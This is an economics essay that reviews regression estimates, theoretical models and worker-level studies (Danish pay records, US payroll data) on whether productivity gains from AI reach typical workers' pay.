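| Pay measure | US, from 1973 | US, from 1997 | Canada, from 1976 | Canada, from 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
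| Average compensation | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Median compensation | 0.68 | 0.33 | −0.17 | −0.51 |
| Production and nonsupervisory compensation | 0.49 | 0.05 | no match | no match |

The US results since 1997 are much weaker for typical workers. The coefficient for median pay is no longer significantly different from zero. For production and nonsupervisory workers, the coefficient is close to zero, and its margin of error excludes even 0.4, the bottom of the range in the 2017 paper. Statistical tests show a break in the relationship for both groups but not for average pay. However, there are only 20 annual observations.

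Greenspon and colleagues trace much of the weakening in the link to the years after the Great Recession, when productivity growth fell sharply but pay growth fell less. The weaker link helped workers in those years, and it doesn't show that faster productivity growth would fail to raise their pay.

The authors distrust the Canadian median figures because they had to estimate hours worked from patchy data. They suggest the link with average pay is weaker in Canada because it is a small, open economy where world prices move pay and productivity. Regions of the United States, which trade heavily with one another, also have coefficients of about 0.5. Stansbury and Summers's earlier estimates for the G7 countries ranged from 0.20 in Japan to 1.55 in Britain. Employers are unlikely to pass on one and a half times a productivity gain, so the British figure suggests the regression also captures other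 things that move with productivity.

These estimates stop before the pandemic and before generative AI. EPI's quarterly index in *The widening productivity-pay gap* runs to the third quarter of 2026, and it gives these annual growth rates:

| Period | Productivity | Production and nonsupervisory pay |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 to end of 2019 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| End of 2019 to end of 2022 | 1.4% | 0.4% |
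| End of 2022 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Productivity growth has sped up by about 0.9 percentage points compared with either the pandemic years or the five years before them. Pay growth has sped up by about 0.8 points compared with the pandemic years, which looks like nearly complete linkage, but it has slowed slightly compared with the five years before, which looks like no linkage. The pre-pandemic comparison is probably fairer because layoffs and high inflation distorted the pandemic years, but neither comparison accounts for unemployment.

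### EPI's reply: other things were not equal

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) responded on the day the paper came out. In *New paper on pay-productivity link does not overturn EPI findings*, it accepted that productivity may have been pushing pay up after the mid-1970s. But the coefficient estimates productivity's effect with other factors held equal, and EPI argued that those factors had changed to workers' disadvantage. It listed weaker unions, a minimum wage that lagged behind inflation, and a Federal Reserve that tolerated higher unemployment.

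EPI then re-ran the regression for production and nonsupervisory workers. It was evidently working from an earlier draft, which controlled for the change in unemployment and had a coefficient on productivity growth of 0.6 both before and after the mid-1970s. EPI instead controlled for the unemployment rate itself, which is more usual in wage equations, and the coefficient for the later period fell to 0.5. Higher unemployment went with much slower pay growth, and the average unemployment rate was about 1.8 points higher after 1975 than before 1973. The constant, which is the pay growth the regression predicts regardless of productivity and unemployment, fell from 2.5 percent a year before 1973 to roughly zero afterward.

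That re-run does little to weaken Stansbury and Summers's argument. The version they published in December 2017 also uses unemployment levels, and its estimate of 0.53 is close to EPI's 0.5. The fall in the constant supports both sides, since Stansbury and Summers say that factors other than productivity steadily pushed pay down.

EPI's other change, dropping the late 1990s, is more troubling. The coefficient fell to 0.3 and was no longer statistically significant, so the result depends heavily on a few years when unemployment was also unusually low. This isn't evidence that the link is zero, because leaving out the period's biggest productivity boom would weaken almost any estimate.

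Later data show how hard it is to separate the effect of productivity growth from that of tight labor markets. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Median wages kept pace with productivity during high-pressure labor markets*, the median wage and productivity both grew 1.7 percent a year in 1996–2002 and 2014–2024. In the other years since 1979, productivity grew 1.2 percent a year and the median wage did not grow. Even if each extra point of productivity growth added a full point to wage growth, the half-point difference in productivity growth would explain less than a third of the 1.7-point difference in wage growth. Most of the rest may come from tight labor markets, though other things also changed between those periods.

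The policy disagreement is narrower than the exchange suggests. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) has since written, in a report on AI, that without technological progress typical pay would have grown far less since 1979 and might have fallen. Stansbury and Summers say that productivity growth alone may not be enough to raise living standards much. The two sides differ mainly in emphasis. EPI thinks bargaining power will decide who gains from AI, while Stansbury and Summers warn against neglecting growth.

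### Can the coefficient be carried over to AI?

On VoxEU, Stansbury and Summers wrote that if technology speeds up productivity growth, typical workers' pay will probably grow faster. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* applies the same historical pattern to AI, with the caveat that a firm may cut staff if demand for its products doesn't grow along with productivity.

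The estimates average over everything that changed productivity in those decades, including personal computers, the internet, better schooling and ordinary investment. Greenspon and colleagues warn that a technology that replaces labor could affect typical pay very differently. For example, *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which AI always raises output per worker but lowers wages if it is a close enough substitute for workers.

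Whether AI resembles earlier technology is disputed. Lazear, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity and Wages*, thought the AI of the time was affecting pay much as computers had, raising it most for skilled workers. They were describing supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labeled. They expected AI that learns without labels to arrive in the distant future, and thought it might affect the most highly skilled jobs. Large language models already do most of their learning from unlabeled text, so the comparison with computers may be weaker than it looked in 2022.

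The data also contain no AI boom from which to estimate a new coefficient. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the bank's president calls the evidence for a lasting rise in productivity growth inconclusive. The existing estimates depend on about three changes in the pace of productivity growth since 1973, so one more could change them a lot.

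If AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth for ten years, productivity ends up 10.5 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Subject to the limits above, the coefficients imply the following for a worker who would have earned $30 an hour without that gain.

| β | Pay after ten years, compared with no AI boost | Extra pay per hour | Pay relative to productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
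| 0.4 | +4.1% | $1.20 | −5.8% |
| 0.7 | +7.2% | $2.20 | −2.9% |
| 1 | +10.5% | $3.10 | no change |

Workers gain in all three cases, but the productivity–pay gap also widens in two of them. Pay rises by almost $2 an hour more with a coefficient of 1 than with 0.4, and the historical evidence doesn't establish which is right. With the coefficient of 0.05 that Greenspon and colleagues found for production and nonsupervisory workers since 1997, the gain would be 0.5 percent, or about 15 cents an hour.

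The table also assumes that AI does not change unemployment, because the regression holds unemployment constant. In Stansbury and Summers's equation for median pay, each extra point of unemployment is associated with pay growth about 0.25 points slower. If AI raised productivity growth by a point but also kept unemployment two points higher for the decade, a productivity coefficient of 0.7 would leave only 0.2 points a year of extra pay growth. After ten years, the median worker's pay would be about 2 percent higher instead of 7 percent. The estimate of the unemployment effect is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero or larger than 0.25 points.

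Job losses could also make the link between productivity and pay look stronger than it is. In the quarter when pandemic layoffs lifted EPI's pay index, its productivity index also rose 3.5 percent. If AI replaced many low-paid workers, the two indexes could rise together again, and in a regression that would look like productivity gains reaching workers.

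## What economic models predict for pay when AI raises output

Regressions on past data can't show what happens if AI affects pay differently from earlier technologies. An economic model can, because it starts from assumptions about what a technology does and works out the consequences for pay. Every model has to respect the identity between pay, productivity and the labor share. If the same price index adjusts pay and output, then for small changes:

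growth in average pay = growth in productivity + growth in the labor share

If productivity rises 10 percent and the labor share starts at 60 percent, average pay rises as long as the share stays above about 54.5 percent. The models differ in how much extra output they predict for a given fall in the share.

### Displacement, new tasks and "so-so" automation

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2019) treats production as a list of tasks that either workers or machines perform. A shirt, for example, needs design, spinning, weaving, accounting and sales. When automation moves a task from workers to machines, it affects employers' total wage bill in two ways. The displacement effect lowers the labor share because workers lose the task. The productivity effect makes production cheaper, so output grows and firms need more workers for the remaining tasks. The wage bill is output multiplied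 by the labor share, so it grows only if the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect. The paper doesn't model how a change in the wage bill divides between jobs and hourly pay.

New tasks for workers raise the labor share, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. They think new tasks explain why pay grew quickly and the labor share held steady through earlier waves of automation. As horse-drawn reapers spread across American farms between about 1850 and 1870, the labor share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent. But work moved to industry, where the labor share was higher and rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890.

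The productivity effect depends on how much a firm saves by using a machine. A machine that does a $20 job for $19 displaces as many workers as one that does it for $2, but it saves $1 instead of $18. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so" and consider them a bigger threat to pay than brilliant ones. Their example is automated customer service, which replaced human staff but is generally regarded as low quality. They add that automation helps workers less where wages are low, because firms save less by replacing them.

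In the invented economy below, workers do six of ten equally important tasks and machines do the other four. AI then lets machines do one more task for 20 percent less than a worker costs.

| | Before AI | With AI, same capital | With AI, after investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 100 | 100.6 | 125.5 |
| Labor share | 60% | 54.5% | 50% |
| Average pay per hour | 60 | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Capital per hour | 100 | 100 | 157 |

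At first the economy has no more machines than before, so firms compete for the existing ones, and the cost of using a machine rises about 14 percent, until it matches the cost of a worker. Output hardly changes and pay falls by 8.5 percent. The higher return on machines then attracts investment. By the time the cost of machines is back to its old level, pay is 4.6 percent higher than before AI. Workers receive only 2.7 of the 25.5 units of extra output, and most of the rest pays for the additional machines. Even so-so automation raises average pay in this example, but only after capital per hour has grown by about 44 percent.

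### Why average pay could rise in the long run

*Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning, 2017) shows that the last column reflects a general result. It compares economies with more and less advanced technology after capital has fully adjusted. Better technology raises average real pay as long as investment goods, such as machines and software, do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Even if they do, at least one type of worker must gain.

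The reasoning is easiest to follow in an economy with one good and one type of worker:

total pay = output − materials − cost of capital

New technology lets firms produce more from the same inputs. Investors will supply as much capital as firms want at the going rate of return, and competition keeps investors from earning more than that. The gain must therefore go to the input in fixed supply, which here is labor.

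This result is consistent with the earlier example. Workers gained less when AI made business software cheaper than when it made household services cheaper, but their pay rose in both cases, and Caselli and Manning ask only whether average pay rises. Their price condition has usually held, since equipment has been getting cheaper relative to consumer goods for decades.

The result depends on several other assumptions, and AI could break some of them. One is that the interest rate stays constant. If an economy's capital is worth three years of output and investors demand one more percentage point of return, capital owners receive an extra 3 percent of output. With a labor share of 60 percent, workers lose 5 percent of their pay, unless the technology raises output enough to make up for it. Caselli and Manning see no particular reason why technology would raise interest rates permanently.

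Another assumption is that technology does not help firms raise their markups over cost. A third is that labor is the only scarce input. Caselli and Manning imagine robots that require a rare mineral, whose owners would collect the gains. For AI, the scarce input might be electricity or advanced chips, at least while producers cannot expand supply quickly.

In Caselli and Manning's model, if machines became identical to people, labor would no longer be scarce. Wages would fall to zero, but so would all prices, an outcome they call "total abundance". They do not model the transition, which could be very hard for anyone who lives on a wage.

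The result also concerns average pay, so a majority of workers could still be paid less, and employers might not want some types of worker at any wage. If people could move freely between occupations, pay would rise for everyone, because employers in occupations that people were leaving would have to pay more. Free movement is a reasonable assumption for students choosing a career but much less so for a 55-year-old translator.

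### How easily AI can replace workers

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms swap one input for another when relative prices change. If AI becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to labor and firms respond by using 2 percent more AI per hour of work, the elasticity is 2. An elasticity of zero means firms need the two in fixed proportions, like trucks and drivers. With a very high elasticity, firms use whichever is cheaper.

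*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* derives the elasticity at which AI starts to lower pay. Its production function is:

output = K^α × [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1 − α)/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and vehicles, and α is its share of income. H is hours of work, a is AI capital, φ is the productivity of AI capital, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. If s is AI's share of the combined contribution of AI and labor, a 1 percent increase in AI capital changes pay by:

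(1 − α) × s − ρ × s percent

The first term is the productivity effect and the second is the displacement effect. Pay falls only if ρ is greater than 1 − α, or equivalently if σ is greater than 1/α. If ordinary capital receives 33 percent of income, this threshold for σ is about 3. The labor share falls whenever σ is greater than 1, so AI raises pay but lowers the labor share when σ is between 1 and about 3.

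The paper uses an elasticity of 2 and sets s at about 0.21. The other rows of the table apply the same formula with different elasticities. Output rises 1.4 percent in every row.

| Elasticity of substitution | Change in labor share from 10% more AI capital | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | +1.4% |
| 2 | −1.0% | +0.35% |
| 3 | −1.4% | about zero |
| 5 | −1.6% | −0.3% |
| Perfect substitutes | −2.1% | −0.7% |

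The paper calls an elasticity of substitution above 3 empirically implausible, because estimates for labor and capital range from about 0.4 to 1.3. But that range is weak evidence about AI, because it mostly describes machinery, buildings and older software, and a system that can write a whole program is a much closer substitute for a programmer than a lathe is for a machinist. The paper acknowledges that direct estimates for labor and AI are scarce.

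The threshold is also a short-run result, because it holds ordinary capital fixed. AI and human workers then share the same buildings and vehicles, which pulls pay down. If firms add ordinary capital until its return is back to the old level, the formula gives rising pay at every elasticity short of perfect substitution. At an elasticity of 2, the increase is about 1 percent instead of 0.35 percent. This agrees with Caselli and Manning, and it suggests that the speed of investment matters as much as the elasticity. The threshold also falls if ordinary capital receives a larger share of income, and would be 2 at a share of 50 percent.

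### The "automation paradox"

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, make the stronger claim that the labor share is above the level that would maximize workers' pay. Hourly pay is the labor share multiplied by output per hour. A higher share gives workers more of each dollar of output, but in their framework it also means that production uses less capital, which can reduce output. Pay can therefore peak at some labor share between 0 and 100 percent. They prove that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), this pay-maximizing share depends only on capital per hour of work.

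The simplest version of their production function has an elasticity of 1:

pay = λ × A × k^(1 − λ)

Here λ is the labor share, k is capital per hour, and A is total factor productivity. Pay is highest when λ equals 1 divided by the natural logarithm of k. If k is 20 and A is 1, pay is 1.99 at a labor share of 60 percent, 2.46 at 33 percent and 2.20 at 20 percent. If the labor share started at 60 percent, automation would raise pay until the share fell to 33 percent, and further automation would lower pay.

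Autor and Kausik fit a more general version to US data from 1954 to 2019 and to data from 11 other rich countries from 1995 onward. They estimate that the labor share is above the pay-maximizing level in all 12 countries. In the United States, a 1 percent fall in the share raises average pay by an estimated 2.4 percent. The share fell about 0.1 percent a year, which would have added about 0.24 points a year to pay growth, or 16 percent of real wage growth over the period. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which by the same method reduced wage growth by about 6 percent.

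The sign of these estimates depends on the units in which we measure capital, which is a serious problem because those units are arbitrary. Autor and Kausik hold A fixed while the labor share changes. In their production function, this means assuming that all the technologies produce the same output in an economy with exactly one unit of capital per hour. A technology with a lower labor share produces more if there is more than one unit of capital per hour, and less if there is less than one.

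Autor and Kausik measure US capital in dollars. Their estimate of 2.4 implies roughly $180 of capital per hour worked, far above one unit, so automation appears to raise output a great deal. If we measure the same capital in thousands of dollars, there are 0.18 units per hour worked. With a labor share of about 62 percent, the formula then implies that a 1 percent fall in the share lowers pay by about 2 percent. The sign changes in this way for any elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 1.5, the range they cite from earlier studies. Because the result depends on the unit chosen for capital, neither the 2.4 nor the 16 percent is reliable evidence that the falling labor share raised pay.

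The theorem is still correct for any given set of technologies. But applying it requires knowing how much output rises when machines take over a task (Acemoglu and Restrepo's productivity effect), and the formula doesn't give that number.

The paper's argument also depends on why the labor share fell. If market power caused the fall, Autor and Kausik would expect lower wages without an offsetting gain in output. In their argument, capital accumulation can lower the labor share only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, and they estimate it at 0.92 for the US. Any fall that raised pay would therefore have to come from new products or production methods. Their wage measure is also an average adjusted for output prices, so even a sound estimate would not show what happened to the median worker's buying power.

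### Workers who gain and workers who lose

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, divide workers by their relationship to AI instead of by education. AI can do the work of customer service staff, routine coders and translators. Machine learning engineers and system architects build AI and are also useful elsewhere. Doctors, teachers and managers neither build AI nor do work that it can take over, but their work benefits from it.

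As AI improves, pay rises in line with GDP for doctors and teachers. It rises faster than GDP for the people who build AI, because the AI industry has to outbid other employers for them. Workers AI can replace keep jobs, but their pay falls in absolute terms, because no employer will pay them more than the price of an AI system that does the same work, and that price keeps falling.

In the model, the ratio of builders' pay to replaceable workers' pay depends only on AI's productivity, not on how many people are in each group. The equations imply that if builders account for half the cost of producing AI, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the ratio. Training more engineers would not narrow the gap, because the AI industry would absorb them.

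The size of the productivity–pay gap would depend heavily on how it was measured. In the competitive version of the model, AI is the only capital and workers make all of it, so workers as a group always receive all of the output. Sherk's method, which compares average pay with productivity in the same prices, would therefore show no gap. A comparison using the median worker would show a large gap if that worker were a translator and none if that worker were a teacher.

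If one company controlled AI, it would charge more, and fewer firms would adopt it. Replaceable workers would lose less and builders would gain less, but total output would be lower and the monopolist would keep some of it as profit.

Because output grows, taxes and transfers could leave everyone better off than before AI. The tax rate on builders first rises and later falls if the aim is only to protect replaceable workers' old standard of living, but it has to keep rising if the aim is to give everyone an equal share of the gains. The model fixes in advance which jobs AI can do, but teachers or engineers could become replaceable as AI improves.

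The results also change when only some people own capital. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, an International Monetary Fund paper by Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), assumes that only capital owners and skilled workers save, and concludes that automation is good for growth and bad for equality.

### Competition or bargaining power?

All of these models explain pay mainly through competition. Sherk does the same in his work for Heritage, attributing unequal pay to technology's uneven effect on the value of workers' skills. Sherk wrote before generative AI, but the argument applies easily to it and implies that pay should rise for people whose work AI makes more valuable and fall for people it can replace.

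EPI attributes the gap between productivity and pay to employers gaining power over workers. In the International Productivity Monitor (2021), Mishel and Bivens tried to measure how much each cause contributed. Between 1979 and 2017, net productivity grew 56 percent and median compensation grew 13 percent, both adjusted for consumer prices, a gap of 43 percentage points.

| Cause | Effect on median pay, points | Share of the gap |
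|---|---|---|
| Unemployment above 5.5 percent | 10.0 | 23% |
| Weaker collective bargaining | 7.9 | 18% |
| Globalization | 5.6 | 13% |
| Large buyers squeezing their suppliers | 3.4 | 8% |
| Noncompete agreements | 2.25 | 5% |
| Outsourcing and similar changes | 2.25 | 5% |
| Employees misclassified as contractors | 1.0 | 2% |
| Weaker overtime rules | 0.3 | 1% |
| Automation and skills | 0 | 0% |
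| Unexplained | 10.3 | 24% |

Unemployment, weaker bargaining and globalization together account for 55 percent of the gap, and the smaller measured causes for another 21 percent. The evidence for these estimates varies a lot. The collective bargaining estimate comes from a statistical study of how unions affect wages, including those of nonunion workers. The noncompete estimate rests on the assumption that use of these agreements has doubled since 1979. The outsourcing estimate is a 15 percent pay penalty multiplied by a guess that 15 percent of employment shifted to contractors.

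The largest estimate depends on which unemployment rate we count as normal. Lowering that benchmark from 5.5 to 5.0 percent raises the estimated effect of excess unemployment from 10.0 to 18.3 points, which is more than two-fifths of the gap.

Mishel and Bivens acknowledge that adding the causes together could count some effects twice, for instance if high unemployment also weakened unions, but they think interactions are at least as likely to make the total effect larger. Their arithmetic also understates the share of the gap that the causes explain. The effects are percentages of the median wage in 2017, and a median worker whose pay had kept up with productivity would have earned about 38 percent more than that wage (1.56 ÷ 1.13), not 43 percent more. Measured against 38 percent, the three main causes explain about 62 percent of the gap, and all the measured causes about 87 percent.

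The zero for automation is the most important entry for AI, but it covers only the years since 1995. Mishel and Bivens doubt that automation had any effect from 1979 to 1995 but give no estimate. They note that the pay advantage of college graduates grew about 70 percent more slowly after 2000 than in the two decades before, and that the gap between median and low-paid workers has been stable since the late 1980s. If computers were steadily raising the value of education, both gaps should have kept widening. Stansbury and Summers tested whether the productivity–pay gap widened faster when productivity grew faster, and they also found little support for technology as the main cause.

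This evidence counts against the explanation Sherk relies on, that technology favors educated workers. It counts less against displacement, because software that took over graduates' tasks could hold down their pay advantage while lowering the labor share. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that displacement sped up over roughly the same decades.

But Acemoglu and Restrepo measure displacement indirectly. They take the change in each industry's labor share, subtract the part that wages and capital costs can explain, and treat the remainder as a change in how tasks are divided between workers and machines. This is valid only if markets are competitive. If an industry's labor share fell because its union collapsed, their method would count the fall as automation. Mishel and Bivens have the opposite problem. If a factory automated and lost its union in the same years, their method could count the whole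 effect as a loss of bargaining power.

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) has applied its explanation of slow wage growth to AI several times. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that policy choices caused the slow growth and that technology had little to do with it. EPI's press release for the report says there is "little to fear" from technology's direct effect on labor markets, and that employers could use AI to raise pay or to tighten their control over workers, depending on the balance of power. In another release, EPI called mass joblessness from AI highly unlikely. In May 2026, EPI (2026) again recommended stronger social insurance, easier union organizing and lower unemployment as the best AI policy.

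For the years after 2007, EPI's accounting assumes that each extra point of unemployment slows median wage growth by about 0.3 points a year. At that rate, if AI kept unemployment two points higher for a decade, median pay would end up about 6 percent lower. That is a bigger loss than the table attributes to weaker overtime rules, misclassification and outsourcing combined. EPI's confidence therefore depends heavily on its forecast that AI will not cause lasting unemployment.

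### What would tell the two explanations apart

A falling labor share fits both explanations. Evidence that employers have power over pay would not decide between them either, because that power slows pay growth relative to productivity only if it increases. Mishel and Bivens cite estimates that employers pay workers 20 to 50 percent less than the value of what they produce. Suppose a worker produces $50 an hour and earns $35, a markdown of 30 percent. If AI raises output to $60 and the markdown stays the same, pay rises to $42, so output and pay both grow 20 percent.

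Comparing pay and productivity at individual firms can also mislead. In a competitive market, a firm whose own software makes its clerks more productive still pays the going rate for clerks. Flat pay at that firm fits Sherk's theory, as long as clerks' pay rises when employers across the market adopt similar software. If the firm shares the gain, that suggests its workers have some bargaining power or are expensive to replace.

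A better test would compare workers who do the same job in the same city and receive the same AI tool, but have different bargaining power. Suppose two hospital groups adopt a billing assistant that raises output per clerk by 20 percent, and only one has a union. Clerks' pay should change by about the same amount at both if competition sets it, but should rise more at the unionized group if bargaining power matters. Comparing areas with different unemployment rates would be less useful, because a shortage of workers raises pay in a competitive market too.

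Profits can also help show whether AI is replacing workers in a competitive market or employers are using it to hold down pay. In the first case, the income workers lose pays for computers, electricity and a normal return for investors. In the second, profits should rise by more than that normal return. The jump in nonfinancial corporations' profits in 2026 fits the second case, but it also fits a temporary period in which a few firms have AI systems that their competitors have not yet matched.

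## Studies that follow workers who use AI

National totals can't show whether AI raised a particular worker's pay. Studies of individual workers come closer, because researchers can compare people who use AI with similar people who don't. Most of these studies measure output, though, and only a few have good data on pay.

### What experiments measure

The best-known result comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, who studied 5,179 customer support workers at a company that introduced an AI assistant. Workers with the assistant resolved about 15 percent more issues an hour, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). Newer and less skilled workers gained the most. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, the 2023 version of the study found no significant help for the most skilled workers. *Generative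 AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, describes this pattern of gains as consistent with AI spreading the best workers' methods to everyone else. At Alibaba, AI also seemed to disrupt the work of top performers.

The 15 percent gain in output doesn't show whether pay rose too. Suppose a support worker earns $20 and resolves two issues an hour. With 15 percent more output, the labor cost of each issue falls from $10 to about $8.70. The experiment measures that $1.30 saving, but not whether the employer keeps it, customers get it through lower prices, or workers eventually get it as a raise. Pay seldom changes during a study that lasts a few months. An employer who shared the gain would probably raise pay for the whole team, so comparing workers with and without the assistant would show no difference in pay.

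It is unclear which workers should expect a raise. If an AI assistant lets a beginner do nearly as much as a ten-year veteran, the employer has less reason to pay the veteran extra. Beginners' pay could rise and veterans' pay could fall, so average pay could rise or fall while output per hour increases.

### Danish surveys and pay records

Finding out whether AI productivity gains reach workers' pay takes detailed pay records for people whose use of AI is known. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, built such a dataset in Denmark. They invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024, and received about 25,000 usable responses each time. The 2024 respondents worked at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including software developers, accountants, teachers, journalists and office clerks. Statistics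 Denmark linked the responses to monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation through December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

About 22 percent of the people invited ended up in the sample, so they might have differed from the rest. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly offered some people a larger prize for taking part. More of them responded, but their answers about AI were much the same as other respondents'.

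The study uses a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of AI = change in users' earnings since November 2022 − change in non-users' earnings over the same months

Humlum and Vestergaard's study compares people in the same occupation and adjusts for age, gender and experience. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users whose employers did not, and other users earned about 4 percent more. But both gaps existed before ChatGPT came out, so the study subtracts them. Humlum and Vestergaard point to the same problem in research on office computers. In the 1990s, one study found that people who used computers at work earned more, and a later one found that people who used pencils did too.

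After the subtraction, the estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages are all close to zero. The study rules out an average effect on earnings larger than 2 percent, or 3 percent without adjusting for users' earnings already growing slightly faster. Daily users did no better, nor did people who said chatbots saved them more than an hour a day. Total hours and the wage bill also changed no differently in workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots than in other workplaces.

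Users estimated that chatbots saved them an average of about 3 percent of their working hours, far less than the 15 percent in customer support. In ordinary jobs, people use chatbots less often and for fewer tasks than in an experiment. About 85 percent of those who saved time spent some of it on other tasks at work, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. Some of the time also went to work that AI had created. About a third of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking AI output or making sure people used it properly. Teachers, for example, now had to detect homework written by AI. The gain in useful output may therefore be smaller than 3 percent.

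Chatbot users who moved to a new occupation did see their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots give newcomers access to expertise they would otherwise lack. The link between chatbot use and switching occupations was strongest in IT support, which requires no formal credentials.

The 12 points are weak evidence about AI, however, because the comparison group is all other workers employed at both dates, most of whom stayed in their occupation. People often change occupation to earn more, whether or not they use AI, so switchers who don't use AI would be a better comparison group. Moving to better-paid occupations accounts for about 3 of the 12 points.

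There were also too few switchers to change average earnings by an amount the study could detect. By the end of 2024, users worked more in their newest occupation than non-users did, by about 4 percent of a full-time job, which suggests roughly four extra switchers for every 100 users. If each of those switchers gained 12 percent, the average user's earnings would rise by about 0.5 percent.

### How much pass-through the Danish data exclude

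A finding of no effect is only as informative as its margin of error. If chatbots save 3 percent of working time and workers produce 3 percent more as a result, full pass-through would raise pay by 3 percent, and the study rules that out. Half pass-through would raise pay by 1.5 percent, which it does not rule out. Dividing the largest effect that remains possible by the time saved gives the highest pass-through still compatible with the data:

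| Group | Time saved, by workers' own estimates | Largest earnings effect not ruled out | Highest pass-through not ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users, 2026 version | 3.0% | 2% | about 67% |
| All users, 2025 version | 2.8% | 1% | about 36% |
| Developers and marketers whose employers encourage AI, 2025 version | about 7% | about 6% | about 86% |

The 2025 rows come from the first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025), whose pay records end in June 2024. The later version has six more months of data but a wider margin of error, so its results are compatible with higher pass-through. The limit for developers and marketers is loose even though they report the largest savings, because each occupation has far fewer workers than the whole sample.

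These limits depend on workers' own estimates of the time they saved. Humlum and Vestergaard cite experiments in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. If the true saving were 1.5 percent, even full pass-through would fit the data. The method also misses any gain that reaches users and non-users alike, such as higher pay across an industry.

The first version also estimated directly that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reached their pay. Humlum and Vestergaard based this estimate on survey answers rather than pay records, comparing how much time people said chatbots saved them with whether they said chatbots had changed their earnings. Someone who saved an extra 10 percent of working time typically reported earning only 0.3 to 0.7 percent more, and the higher figure applies where employers encouraged chatbots. Because the estimate compares percentage changes,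 a worker whose pay equals 60 percent of output would receive about 2 to 4 cents of each extra dollar of output.

Humlum and Vestergaard warned that the pay records were too noisy to confirm pass-through this small, and the 2026 version leaves the estimate out of its abstract and conclusion. It kept the survey question about earnings, and 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had made no difference. But workers often don't know why they got a raise. If AI helped a company give everyone a 3.5 percent raise instead of 3 percent, hardly anyone would credit a chatbot, so the survey could understate pass-through.

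Low pass-through would not be unusual. The 2025 version cites research on Swedish workers in which 26 percent of changes in an individual's productivity reached pay, compared with 10 percent of changes in a firm's productivity. Other estimates for firms range from 5 to 15 percent. A result in that range for AI would fall well within the Danish estimate's margin of error.

### Could Danish pay have responded?

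Humlum and Vestergaard argue that Danish pay can respond quickly even though collective agreements cover 81 percent of workers, because most agreements no longer fix individual wages. Since the 1980s, Danish unions and employers have moved much of the bargaining to individual firms, and most workers in the 11 occupations negotiate with their employer every year. Of the workers in those occupations who are covered by an agreement, about 59 percent have their pay set entirely at the firm, and another 22 percent negotiate above a central minimum. Almost all covered software developers are in the first group. Teachers are the main exception, with 96 percent on centrally set pay.

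If rigid pay explained the result, chatbots should have affected earnings more for developers, whose pay is more flexible, than for teachers. Humlum and Vestergaard find no systematic difference. Earnings changes over the period also varied by about 30 percentage points among otherwise similar workers, so pay could move for other reasons.

The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that Danish pay could not have moved, but it doesn't show that pay had enough time to adjust. People who began using chatbots in 2023 had been through only one or two annual negotiations by the end of 2024. The comparison between developers and teachers is also weak evidence because the estimates for single occupations are imprecise.

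The result is also puzzling for economic theory. In a competitive market, workers who become more productive through their own efforts should be able to earn more, since they could take their skills to another employer. That reasoning doesn't apply to workers whose employer bought the tool. Humlum and Vestergaard found no raises in either case. They suggest that some workers might accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their jobs easier or more interesting. People who use a chatbot without their employer's involvement may also find it hard to bargain over a gain the employer hasn't noticed.

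### American payroll data

The largest American study finds a change in employment but little change in pay. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month through June 2026. It ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall has grown from 15 percent in July 2025, and it comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. Older workers show no comparable gap.

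The data show little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay was not clearly linked to exposure for young new hires, and it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older ones. These differences are small compared with the change in employment.

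Base pay excludes bonuses, commissions, overtime and stock, which matter most in the well-paid jobs where AI exposure is highest. Like EPI's pay line, it would miss any gains that employers shared through stock. Steady pay per job also hides a loss for young workers as a group. With 19 percent fewer jobs, their total pay is about 19 percent lower.

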